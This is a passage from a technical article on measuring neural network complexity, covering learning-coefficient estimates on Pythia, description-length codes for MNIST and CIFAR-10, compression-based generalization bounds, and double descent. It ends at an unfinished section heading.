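Summing over all directions gives exactly half the effective dimensionality. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, derive this formula and identify it as half of MacKay's count, γ. With κ = 1, the sum equals γ/2 computed for n/log n observations instead of n. The sampling method therefore also depends on a scale α, which the user sets through κ and β.

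The two methods differ where the loss is not quadratic. Along a direction where the loss rises as u⁴, nβu⁴ averages ¼ over the samples, provided that the localizing term is weak enough. The direction therefore adds ¼ to the sampling estimate, half of what a quadratic direction adds, and nothing to the curvature estimate.

The linear example shows that in a quadratic model at finite n, the estimate can be far from the true λ and still give the right penalty. With n = 10,000, nβ is 1,086, and κ = 1 gives an estimate of 5.5, while the true λ is 500. Multiplying the estimate by log n gives 51 nats, the same as the exact penalty.

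The match is so close because the example has only very strong and very weak directions, for which the two formulas nearly agree. A direction in between, with ns = 10, adds 1.2 nats to the exact penalty but 2.4 to the estimated one. If the eigenvalues fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on over 1,000 directions, the estimated penalty is about 231 nats and the exact one is 149, which is a substantial error but much smaller than BIC's.

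### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions, are the main test of LLC estimates because Aoyagi's theorem gives their learning coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with these exact values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. The estimates were accurate at exact minima of the population loss and at the weights found by stochastic gradient descent, where they used the same data to train the network and to estimate its LLC.

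This is strong evidence that the sampler can work in very high dimensions, but deep linear networks are an easy case in some respects. Their loss is a polynomial in the weights, and they compute only linear functions. The theorem gives only the smallest coefficient, so the comparison also assumes that the tested weights attain it.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives exact LLCs for networks with one layer of hidden units that square their input. In such a network with ten inputs, five outputs and no biases, each hidden unit has 15 weights. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the square of that constant leaves the network's output unchanged, so each unit has 14 effective parameters. With ten units, the typical LLC is therefore 70, compared with a d/2 of 75. The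 LLC cannot keep growing with width, because the outputs are five quadratic functions with 55 coefficients each. With 300 units, the typical LLC is 137.5, while d/2 is 2,250.

These formulas hold for typical weight settings, but a solution that uses fewer distinct units can have a smaller LLC. Cullen and colleagues applied the theory to grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples long before it starts to generalize. Their estimated LLCs tracked the onset of generalization on modular addition.

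Most networks have no known exact value to check the estimates against. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. Stronger weight penalties also lowered the estimates. They say that they cannot calibrate these numbers and that the useful comparison is between models that differ in a single factor.

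Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC does not change when the weights are rescaled, or under any other smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Cullen and colleagues contrast this with Hessian-based measures of flatness, for which the known fixes handle only limited changes, such as rescaling whole layers. At finite n, however, the estimated LLC depends somewhat on the scale of the weights, because the localizing term uses distance in weight space, which changes when the weights are rescaled.

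### Sampling inside a language model

Ji and colleagues tested the estimator on Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers released 154 checkpoints from its training. They divided the model into 144 components: 128 attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and 16 MLPs, which are blocks of ordinary hidden units. An attention head has about 2 million parameters and an MLP about 34 million. The model's task was to predict the closing brackets in strings of nested brackets.

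Ji and colleagues changed one component of the model at a time and measured the divergence between the predictions of the original and altered models. They accepted only samples that preserved the model's behavior. Among other conditions, the divergence could not exceed 0.02 nats, and no group of weights could move by more than half its typical size. They computed the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues separately so they could subtract the part of each estimate that curvature explains.

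At α = 10⁻⁴, with each weight measured in units of its typical size, the part of the estimate not due to curvature was 0.03 percent of the total in the median case and less than 0.33 percent in nine cases out of ten. This share rose to 9.5 percent when the weights moved by about 40 percent of their typical size, but at that distance only 18 percent of component-checkpoint pairs kept all their samples within the permitted region. For these components, the sampling method therefore gave nearly the same result as the curvature count but took much more computation.

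The count also did not settle on a single value as α decreased. Each tenfold reduction of α between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ multiplied the count by about four, and it grew even faster below that. It would have leveled off if there were a clear gap between directions that the data constrain and directions that they leave free. Maddox and colleagues had described a gap between a few large eigenvalues and many near zero as typical of trained networks. Ji and colleagues found none, although they studied single components on a narrow task and not the Hessian of a whole network. Without a gap, no value of α is the natural one to use for the count.

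At large α the estimate approaches the sum of the eigenvalues divided by 2α, so it is not a count. Ji and colleagues compared the estimates at α = 0.1 with the effect of removing each component from the final model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 on the bracket strings but only 0.16 on natural text containing brackets. In this range the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the sum of the Fisher eigenvalues, so that simpler quantity would have worked equally well.

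The standard SGLD settings caused a different problem because every chain ended outside the region where the model's predictions were preserved. With κ = 100, the localizing term alone lets each weight vary by about 0.1, whereas typical weights in this model are roughly 0.01 to 0.02 in size. Ji and colleagues ran chains of 160 updates on five components and on the full model at four checkpoints. By the end, the weights had moved by about 3 times their typical size at a step size of 10⁻⁵ and about 7 times at 10⁻⁴.

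Most of the estimates were negative, with a median of −172 for the smaller step size at the usual β. The gradient in each update had in effect fine-tuned the model on the bracket strings. In one of these runs, the full model's loss on closing brackets at the final checkpoint fell from 1.38 to 0.81 nats. This part of the test is unfavorable to the estimator, because Pythia's weights come from training on general text and do not minimize the loss on brackets. That mismatch does not explain the displacement, which comes almost entirely from the added noise.

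Making κ larger does not help. Ji and colleagues calculate that keeping the chains within the region requires a κ of about 700,000, at which the gradient of the loss has a negligible effect and the samples reflect only the localizing term. They therefore constrain the samples to the region directly. Their evidence covers one model and one synthetic task. It does not overturn the results on deep linear networks, but it shows that common settings can fail badly in a language model. Urdshals and colleagues, who estimated LLCs for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, note that the true values are unknown at this scale and use compressibility as an independent check.

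The LLCs of a network's components do not add up to the LLC of the whole network. If the loss is (u + v)², where u belongs to one component and v to another, each component alone has an LLC of ½, and so does the pair. If the loss is u²v², each alone has an LLC of zero, because changing only one of u and v from zero has no effect, but the pair has an LLC of ½. In Pythia's first layer, the estimates for the eight attention heads summed to 4.14, but the estimate for all eight together was 3.90.

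### Training in a random subspace

Another approach measures how many adjustable numbers a network needs in order to learn a task. Start from weights w₀ and write

w = w₀ + Pz

where P is a fixed random matrix with d rows and D columns. Training then adjusts only the D numbers in z, so the weights can move only within a random D-dimensional slice of weight space. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest D that reaches a chosen level of performance, often 90 percent of what training all the weights achieves.

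The intrinsic dimension of pretrained language models can be tiny. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. By adjusting only 200 numbers, they reached 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning. According to Urdshals and colleagues, the model has 335 million parameters, or about 1.7 million for each number adjusted. Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension and that larger models tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension after the same number of pretraining updates.

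A random slice can contain a good solution because solutions fill large regions of weight space. In three dimensions, a random line through a point will almost certainly miss another given line, but a random plane will almost certainly cross it. Similarly, if a task imposes c independent linear constraints on d weights, the solutions form a flat set of dimension d − c, and a random slice of dimension D almost certainly meets it once D reaches c. In this idealized case, c also equals 2λ, so the two counts agree.

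In practice, the intrinsic dimension and the curvature count measure different things, because the intrinsic dimension depends on where training starts. In the linear example, ten strong directions determine the fit, so a random slice with D = 10 is enough if training starts from zero. If the starting weights already fit the data, the intrinsic dimension is 0, but the loss has the same ten strongly curved directions, so the curvature count is still 10. RoBERTa's 200 numbers therefore describe only the change from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one, and leave out everything in the 335 million starting weights, including most of the model's knowledge of language.

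The performance threshold is also loose. If full fine-tuning labels 88 percent of the sentence pairs correctly, a run that reaches about 79 percent meets the 90 percent criterion. But the evidence depends on weights whose total loss over all n examples is within about 1 nat of the minimum. A stricter threshold would generally require a larger D, so the intrinsic dimension, like the other counts, depends on a chosen scale. Urdshals and colleagues say it is unclear how the intrinsic dimension relates to the effective dimension of the pretrained model.

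## Description lengths that do not count parameters

Effective dimensions keep the form of the asymptotic penalty but replace d with a better number. The penalty (d/2) log n only approximates certain code lengths when n is large, and MDL also allows a code length to be measured directly. If a receiver can recover the data exactly from a message, the length of that message is a valid description length, however many weights the model has and whether or not it is identifiable or contains the true distribution.

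The sender and receiver have to agree on the code before the sender sees the data. If ℓ(x) is the number of bits for data set x, and no message is the beginning of another, then by Kraft's inequality the sum of 2^(−ℓ(x)) over all data sets is at most 1. Short messages for some data sets therefore mean long messages for others. If labels are uniformly random, the chance that a code saves ten or more bits is less than 1 in 1,000, for any n, so a short message is evidence of real structure. A long message proves little, because another code might do better. For this reason, Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, count a model as good if it has at least one good encoding.

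### The prequential code

The prequential code never sends the parameters. For example, a sender might transmit the results of eight coin tosses, seven heads and one tail. Before each toss, the sender and receiver both estimate the probability of heads as (heads so far + ½) / (tosses so far + 1), a rule that Grünwald and Roos give for the Bernoulli model. The sender then encodes the toss using that estimate.

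| Toss | Outcome | Estimated probability of heads | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | heads | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 3 | heads | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 4 | tails | 0.88 | 2.08 |
| 5 | heads | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 6 | heads | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 7 | heads | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 8 | heads | 0.81 | 0.21 |

The total is 4.34 nats. A fair-coin code needs 5.55 nats, and the best coin in hindsight, with p = 7/8, needs 3.01. The excess over the best coin, 1.32 nats, is the regret, which comes from not knowing p in advance. Without the added ½, the estimate after three heads would be 1, and the tail would take infinitely many nats to send.

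For the 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, the same rule has a regret of about 3.7 nats, almost exactly the regret under NML. After i tosses, the error in the estimate adds about 1/(2i) nats to the code length of the next toss, and these additions sum to about ½ log n. In a regular model with d parameters, the extra code length is d/(2i) per step, so the total is (d/2) log n. The parameter count enters only because it sets how quickly such a model learns. A network whose extra code length per step stays below d/(2i) has a smaller regret, whatever its d. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* expresses the description length of the final model as the area between the learning curve and the final loss.

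If the model is wrong, the regret of a prequential code can differ from (d/2) log n even with one parameter. Suppose the model fixes the variance at 1 but the data have variance 4. Estimating the mean from i points then adds 2/i nats on average to the code length of the next point, so the regret grows as 2 log n, against ½ log n for the Bayesian code. When two models have no distribution in common, at least one is wrong, so this can distort the choice between them. De Rooij and Grünwald (2005), in *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity*, found that a prequential code did relatively badly at choosing between the Poisson and geometric distributions in small samples.

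To use the code with a network, the sender and receiver share the inputs, the architecture, the initial weights, the training settings and a random seed. The sender encodes a first block of labels without a model. Both sides train on that block, and the sender uses the trained network to encode the next block, and so on. The receiver can repeat every training run exactly, so the sender never transmits a weight. Flat directions add nothing to the description length, and the trained weights need not maximize the likelihood. Dropout and early stopping are part of the agreed procedure.

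The method works in blocks because exact one-by-one coding would require retraining from scratch after every example. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) instead updates the model once after each example. Training a language model in a single pass over its data is nearly the same procedure, so the training losses, each measured before the update, add up to a code length for all the training text.

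### Sending the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10

Blier and Ollivier compared several codes for the labels of two ten-class datasets, the 60,000 MNIST digits and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs.

| Code | MNIST (kbits) | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (kbits) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | > 8,600 | 98.4% | > 428,000 | 92.9% |
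| Two-part, compressed network | > 400 | 98.4% | > 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace | > 9.28 | 90% | > 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The entries marked ">" cover the weights but not the labels. Blier and Ollivier took the accuracies and network sizes for these rows from other groups' work.

The prequential code for MNIST from a convolutional network of depth 8 is about 2,800 nats long, or 0.05 nats per digit. That total includes the loss from every bad prediction early in the sequence. The code is 135,000 nats shorter than the one from guessing, whereas under BIC a perfect classifier with a million weights was 5.4 million nats worse than guessing. On CIFAR-10 the best code came from a larger convolutional network with data augmentation and batch normalization.

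Large networks predict poorly at the start of the sequence, which adds to their total code length. On CIFAR-10, the best network's predictions beat guessing after 1,000 examples, but its total code length fell below that of guessing only after 5,000. Blier and Ollivier reduced this early excess by switching between models during the sequence, and even switching between copies of one network with different stopping times helped.

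The variational code sends a distribution over weights. Its length is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution to the prior, plus the average loss under the distribution. A weight that can vary widely without harm therefore adds little to the length. Training by this method minimizes the description length directly, yet it compressed the data much less than the prequential code did. (The article's text gives the MNIST result as 24.1 kbits with 95.5 percent accuracy, slightly different from its table.) Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimization was imperfect, that the family of distributions was too simple, or that even the exact Bayesian code is longer than the prequential one. They doubt that the prior was the cause, because several priors gave similar results. Too simple a family would fit the behavior of singular models, since a normal distribution with independent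 weights cannot follow a curve such as vw = 1.

The variational code did pass one useful test by distinguishing random labels from true ones. A network with three hidden layers of 200 units can fit random MNIST labels perfectly under ordinary training. Under variational training on random labels, the weights stored no information and the code length settled at that of guessing. On the true labels, the network compressed the data, and the weights accounted for half of the description length.

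For regular models, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all add (d/2) log n, so there was no obvious reason to expect such large gaps between them. Blier and Ollivier point out that deep networks usually meet none of the conditions for that result.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses the variational and prequential codes to measure how easily a small classifier can extract a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal representations.

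It was also unclear in what sense the prequential code contains a description of the trained weights, since every bit of it encodes a label. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for networks that end training with almost zero loss, the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights under a particular code. This code assigns short codewords to weights that training would reach for many plausible labelings. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation between regret and generalization error was above 0.9. Some correlation is expected, because each term of the prequential code is a loss on examples the network has not yet trained on.

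### The cost of a weight depends on its precision

Computers commonly store a weight as a 32-bit number, and a two-part code that copies those bits is wasteful. A million weights take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as are needed to encode the CIFAR-10 labels by guessing uniformly among the ten classes. The BIC penalty is only 7.9 bits per weight at n = 60,000, so the other 24 bits specify digits that the data could not determine in a regular model.

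In a singular model, most of the 7.9 bits can be unnecessary too. The sender only needs to specify a region of weight space where the loss hardly changes. The description length is the logarithm of the ratio of the total volume to the volume of that region. For the tanh unit fitted to pure noise, the region with a²b² < 0.0001 covers 0.056 of the unit square, so specifying it takes 2.9 nats. In a regular model with two parameters, the region's volume would be proportional to the tolerance, 0.0001, and specifying it would take 9.2 nats plus a constant.

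Urdshals and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Redundancy is the length of a code beyond that of the code for the true distribution. They proved that a two-part code exists such that, for independent data from any distribution in the model, the redundancy is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

This is Watanabe's penalty, with the same learning coefficient λ and multiplicity m. The proof constructs the code as follows:

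1. For a tolerance ε, the sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions such that every distribution in the model is within a divergence of ε from one on the list.
2. Each distribution on the list gets a name of length log(total volume / V), where V is the volume of weight settings whose distributions lie within ε of it. A distribution that many weight settings produce therefore has a short name.
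3. The sender finds the maximum-likelihood distribution and names the closest entry on the list. With ε proportional to 1/n, as for a regular model, this rounding lengthens the data part by only a bounded amount.
4. By the volume law, V is about ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) up to a constant factor. Setting ε proportional to 1/n gives a name of length λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a bounded term.

The entry that the sender names depends on the data, so its volume could differ from the volume around the truth. To limit the difference, Urdshals and colleagues assume that every distribution in the model gives each outcome at least a fixed positive probability. The divergence then behaves almost like a squared distance, and the two volumes differ by at most a constant factor.

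Other assumptions are harder to accept for language models. The proof requires independent, realizable data, but the tokens in a text depend on one another. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each chunk of text as long as the model's context window as one observation, which suits pretraining but not fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The theorem proves that a short code exists but does not supply one, because nobody can compute the volumes for a large network.

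### Rounding the weights of Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection with practical compression on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They limited each weight to a range from −r to r and rounded it to an evenly spaced grid, choosing r to minimize the increase in loss. They then found the smallest number of grid levels, n_q, that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They chose this tolerance because the loss curves bend sharply near it. Other tolerances gave similar results.

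Urdshals and colleagues repeated this at checkpoints throughout training and compared n_q with the estimated LLC. Within each model, n_q rose with the LLC, and linear fits that excluded some checkpoints had an R² of about 0.98. The fits were worse when they set r to the largest weight instead. Replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations gave the same pattern, but weaker, and for the largest model the relation flattened late in training.

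The comparison within a single training run is weaker evidence than the R² suggests, because both the LLC and n_q mostly rise during training. Almost any quantity that grows steadily over training would correlate with n_q, and the curves look much the same with the training step in place of the LLC.

There is also a discrepancy between the theory and the results. Urdshals and colleagues argue that a rounding cell should have no more volume than the region of weights within the tolerance ε, which gives

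bits per weight = log₂ n_q ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

According to this formula, the number of bits is linear in the LLC, so the number of levels should grow exponentially with the LLC. But they find that the number of levels grows linearly, and they describe this as what the formula predicts. The quality of the fit cannot distinguish linear from exponential growth, because a straight line fits a logarithmic curve with an R² of 0.98 even when the number of levels triples across the range.

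The sizes disagree by much more. At ε = 0.5 the logarithm is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds, so this is less than 0.0001 bits even for the smallest model, while the coarsest grid in the experiment has three values and takes 1.6 bits per weight. A tolerance of 0.5 is far from the small ε that the volume law needs, and the formula drops a constant factor that can be very large in millions of dimensions.

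The formula also ignores the shape of the region. A cube can have less volume than a long, thin valley and still not fit inside it. In the two-weight ReLU network, the rounding error has to be smaller than the width of the valley around vw = 1, however long the valley is. Uniform rounding therefore cannot take full advantage of flat directions. The experiments support the claim that networks with larger LLC estimates are harder to compress, but they do not confirm the formula.

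### When normalized maximum likelihood fails

The NML code has the smallest worst-case regret of any code, but that regret is infinite for many simple models. The Poisson distribution has one parameter, its mean μ, and its Fisher information is 1/μ. The volume term in Rissanen's expansion is the logarithm of the integral of 1/√μ, and that integral diverges over all positive μ. The geometric distribution, which also has one parameter, has the same problem.

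Limiting μ to a finite range makes the volume finite, but the limit is arbitrary. By de Rooij and Grünwald's formulas, the Poisson model's penalty exceeds the geometric model's by 0.5 nats if the limit is 10 and by 2.0 nats if it is 1,000. In their experiments, the most dependable method was a Bayesian code that uses Jeffreys' prior and treats the first observation as given.

For classifiers, the parametric complexity is finite but can be useless. Suppose a network can fit every possible labeling of the 60,000 digits. Then the maximized likelihood of each of the 10^60,000 label sequences is 1, or approaches 1 as the weights grow. These likelihoods add up to 10^60,000, so the parametric complexity is 60,000 × log 10, or 138,000 nats. The complete NML code is then exactly as long as guessing, for the true labels as well as for random ones. The parametric complexity can never exceed 138,000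 nats on this dataset, so the 5.5 million nats from (d/2) log n is far above the worst case.

The worst case is the wrong standard here because NML treats all labelings equally, and nearly all of them are noise. Grünwald and Roos describe a general version of NML that multiplies the likelihood by a "luckiness function" of the parameters before maximizing. This makes the code shorter for data that fit the favored parameter values and longer for other data. A suitable function also makes the complexity finite in cases like the Poisson model, but the user must choose it, much as a Bayesian must choose a prior.

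Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, derive an expansion for singular networks by replacing Jeffreys' prior with one that also favors small weights. If sᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix and the prior has a scale of 1, their simplified penalty is

(d/2) log n + ½ Σ log(sᵢ + 1/n)

They call the contribution of the near-zero eigenvalues "negative complexity" because the second term is strongly negative when most eigenvalues are tiny. But the two terms add up to ½ Σ log(1 + n·sᵢ), the same expression as the exact penalty in linear regression, so a flat direction adds nothing and the total is never negative.

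The 2021 version of their paper approximates the logarithm by a quadratic around the average eigenvalue and concludes that the negative term eventually dominates as the network grows. This must be an artifact of the approximation, since the exact sum cannot be negative. That version presents the criterion as a theoretical justification for short description lengths and says it is not meant for practical model selection.

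### Error bounds from compressed size

A short description of a network also limits how much worse it can do on new data than on its training data. Choose a code for networks before seeing the data, and let C be the length in bits of the trained network's code. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + Δ √[(C log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2n)]

where Δ is the range of the loss. (In practice a small term for encoding C itself is also necessary.) The argument is that a code has few short messages, so few networks with short codes exist, and it is unlikely that any of them fits the data well by chance. The number of weights does not appear.

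A bound is "vacuous" if it is no better than the error of random guessing. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, but only for versions of GPT-2 so heavily compressed that they wrote ungrammatical text. Each document counted as one observation in these bounds. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) used an inequality for dependent data to count tokens instead, and gave non-vacuous bounds for models up to LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, on a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. The only compression was rounding the weights to 2, 3 or 4 bits after training.

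A rough calculation shows why this works. At 2 bits per weight, the model takes 140 billion bits, or about 0.12 bits per token, and the square root in the formula is about 0.2. Lotfi and colleagues mix the model's predictions with a little uniform guessing to keep the loss bounded. With 10 percent guessing and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the range Δ is about 18 bits. The complexity term is then about 3.6 bits per token, compared with a loss of 15 bits for random guessing.

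These bounds limit the expected loss on newly drawn next tokens for the contexts in the training text, not the loss on new contexts, so they cover less than ordinary generalization. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this expected loss is still informative because the next token is often uncertain. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an approximation of it had a 97.9 percent correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

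Two papers extend the method to models that start from a pretrained network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models that learn from automatically checked answers, and encodes only the change that further training makes to the weights. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers models that grade text, and encodes only a small added module. The pretrained weights add nothing to either code length because the receiver already has them. This is valid as long as those weights do not depend on the new data.

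The bounds are less successful at explaining why ordinary networks generalize. *Position* (2025), a critique of generalization measures, examined an earlier version of the method for image classifiers. The complexity term stayed almost flat as the training set grew, and the bound depended mostly on the errors that compression introduced. The original networks often had almost no training error, so the bound measured the quality of the compression more than the behavior of the networks.

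## What a parameter count can and cannot tell you

Code lengths, sampling estimates and sensitivity measures all take extra computation, sometimes dozens of training runs, while a parameter count takes none. The count would still be a useful rough guide if, among networks trained on the same data, those with more parameters tended to predict worse.

### One network, two sets of labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, then trained the same architectures again after replacing every label with a random one. Random labels have nothing to do with the pictures, so a network can fit them only by memorizing them. The optimizer and its settings stayed the same. These are the results without data augmentation or weight decay:

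| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (reduced) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

After training on random labels, all four networks classified new photographs no better than guessing.

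Inception has the same number of parameters whether it is trained on true or random labels, and it fits both perfectly. BIC therefore gives it about the same score in both cases, −8.9 million nats, although its test accuracy is 86 percent with true labels and 10 percent with random ones. The evidence itself would differ, because on average no code can send random labels in fewer than the 115,000 nats that guessing takes, whereas the best prequential code for the true labels took about 31,000.

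Accuracy did not follow parameter count across the four architectures either. The smallest network was the least accurate, the largest was the second least accurate, and Inception was 33 points more accurate than the largest despite having 5 percent fewer weights.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can memorize any labels on n different inputs, each consisting of q numbers, with 2n + q weights. Their construction uses q weights to project the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same point. It uses n biases to place one hidden unit's bend just before each point, so the first unit is active at every point, the second at all but the first, and so on. Setting the n outgoing weights from left to right then corrects the output at each point without changing it at earlier points. For CIFAR-10, this comes to 103,072 weights, less than a tenth of the number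 in any of the four networks.

Any measure that depends only on the architecture has the same value for both sets of labels, so it can't explain why one trained network generalizes and the other doesn't. The experiment doesn't show whether measures of the trained weights, such as the LLC, can explain the difference.

### The count across 2,187 networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 complexity measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width) and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 2,187 combinations. They stopped training at a cross-entropy of about 0.01, when nearly every network labeled over 99 percent of its training images correctly, so the gap between training and test accuracy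 nearly equaled the test error.

They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that compares the networks in pairs. It is 1 if the measure orders every pair the same way as the gap does, and −1 if it reverses every pair. For the parameter count, τ was −0.175. Networks with more parameters tended slightly toward smaller gaps, so a penalty that rises with the count tends to rank networks in the wrong order.

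Of the seven settings, only depth and width change the parameter count. Among networks that differed only in depth, the correlation τ between the count and the gap was −0.909, so the network with more parameters had the smaller gap in about 95 percent of pairs. For width, τ was −0.171, or about 59 percent of pairs. The other five settings also changed the gap, but they leave the count the same, so it cannot predict their effects. One of the best measures, with τ = 0.484, was based on how far one can perturb the weights, relative to their size, before the training error rises.

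Jiang and colleagues also show how such correlations can mislead. A measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would reach τ = 0.362, higher than most of the measures they tested. They therefore also compute τ within groups of networks that differ in a single setting and average the results. The depth-only measure then falls to 0.11, and the parameter count scores −0.154. Even then, a setting could change the measure and the gap separately, with no causal link between the two.

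Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that classical learning theory has theorems linking the simplicity of a whole model class to generalization, and that these theorems do not require the world to be simple. Newer explanations instead call an individual trained model simple, because its weights are small or its description is short, without a comparable theorem. Calling the model simple then makes an unproved assumption look like an established principle. The paper criticizes explanations of why networks that fit their training data perfectly still generalize, but the same point applies to rankings like Jiang's. If a measure ranks one family of image classifiers well, calling it a complexity measure gives no reason to expect the same on other data.

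The objection is too strong for compressed networks, because error bounds based on compressed size do apply to an individual network. But these bounds depend only on how few short codewords there are, which is again a property of a class of networks. They therefore hold even for a code that assigns short codewords to complicated networks.

### One parameter that fits anything

A model with few parameters is not necessarily simple either. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the textbook example of a classifier that labels a number x by the sign of sin(αx). Its only parameter is α, but it can fit any labeling of arbitrarily many suitably placed points.

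The value α = 101π fits the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 with labels plus, minus and plus, because αx is then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, whose sines are positive, negative and positive. In general, α/π is 1 plus a 10ⁱ term for each i-th point with a minus label. Each 10ⁱ term flips the sign at the i-th point, leaves the signs at earlier points unchanged and changes αx only slightly at later points.

With 20 such points, BIC adds a penalty of ½ log 20, or 1.5 nats, for a model that can fit every one of the million possible labelings. The description length is much larger, because the sender has to transmit one binary digit of α per point. That takes 13.9 nats, exactly as many as sending the labels directly, so the model compresses nothing. BIC's penalty is too small because it assumes that a parameter needs only about ½ log n nats of precision.

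### Double descent

In the classical picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. It falls while the model fits real patterns and rises once the model starts fitting noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) studied models beyond the size needed to fit the training data exactly and found that test error falls a second time, a pattern called double descent.

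Belkin and colleagues' cleanest experiment used random Fourier features on 10,000 MNIST digits. The features are fixed, so fitting is linear regression, and the number of parameters per output equals the number of features. When more than one set of coefficients fit the data exactly, they chose the shortest coefficient vector. As they added features, test error fell and then rose to a peak at 10,000, where the fit first became exact and the model could not classify new digits at all. With more features, the error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum. The length of the coefficient vector also peaked at 10,000 features and then shrank. They attribute the second drop in error to this shrinkage, since a larger set of features contains smoother functions that pass through the same points. In a one-dimensional example with ten points, going from 40 to 4,000 features reduced the scaled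 length from 695 to 159.

They found the same pattern in a network with one hidden layer trained on 4,000 digits. The peak came at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units, because squared loss requires the network to match ten output values for every digit. By the same rule, they estimated that fitting ImageNet, which has a million images and a thousand classes, would take about a billion weights. But in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Inception V3 fitted 95 percent of random ImageNet labels with roughly 25 million weights. Getting a label right is easier than matching a thousand numbers, so the threshold cannot be calculated from d and n alone.

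Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, drew the same conclusion from standard deep networks. They trained versions of ResNet18 ranging from very narrow to the usual width on CIFAR-10, each for 4,000 passes through the data. When they mislabeled 15 percent of the training images, test error peaked near the width at which the network could just fit the training set. With clean labels, test error only plateaued there on CIFAR-10 but still peaked on CIFAR-100.

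Adding training data, label noise or data augmentation moved the peak in test error towards larger networks, so more data can make a network of fixed size perform worse. In one translation experiment, some Transformers did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. A large network can also pass through the peak as it trains longer, so that its test error falls, rises and falls again.

Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of samples on which it reaches almost zero training error. Test error peaks where this number is close to n, the actual number of training samples. They use an error threshold of 0.1, but admit that they have no principled way to choose it or to determine how wide the critical region around the peak is.

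Past the interpolation threshold, training loss hardly changes as networks grow, so adding (d/2) log n to it favors the smallest network, even though test error falls with size in the second descent. The peak in test error is avoidable, though. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes it as appearing when training uses no early stopping or regularization. Double descent also occurs outside deep learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back three decades before its rediscovery, shows it in both a linear model and a ResNet-18, and adds that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible.

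### Folding the curve back into a U

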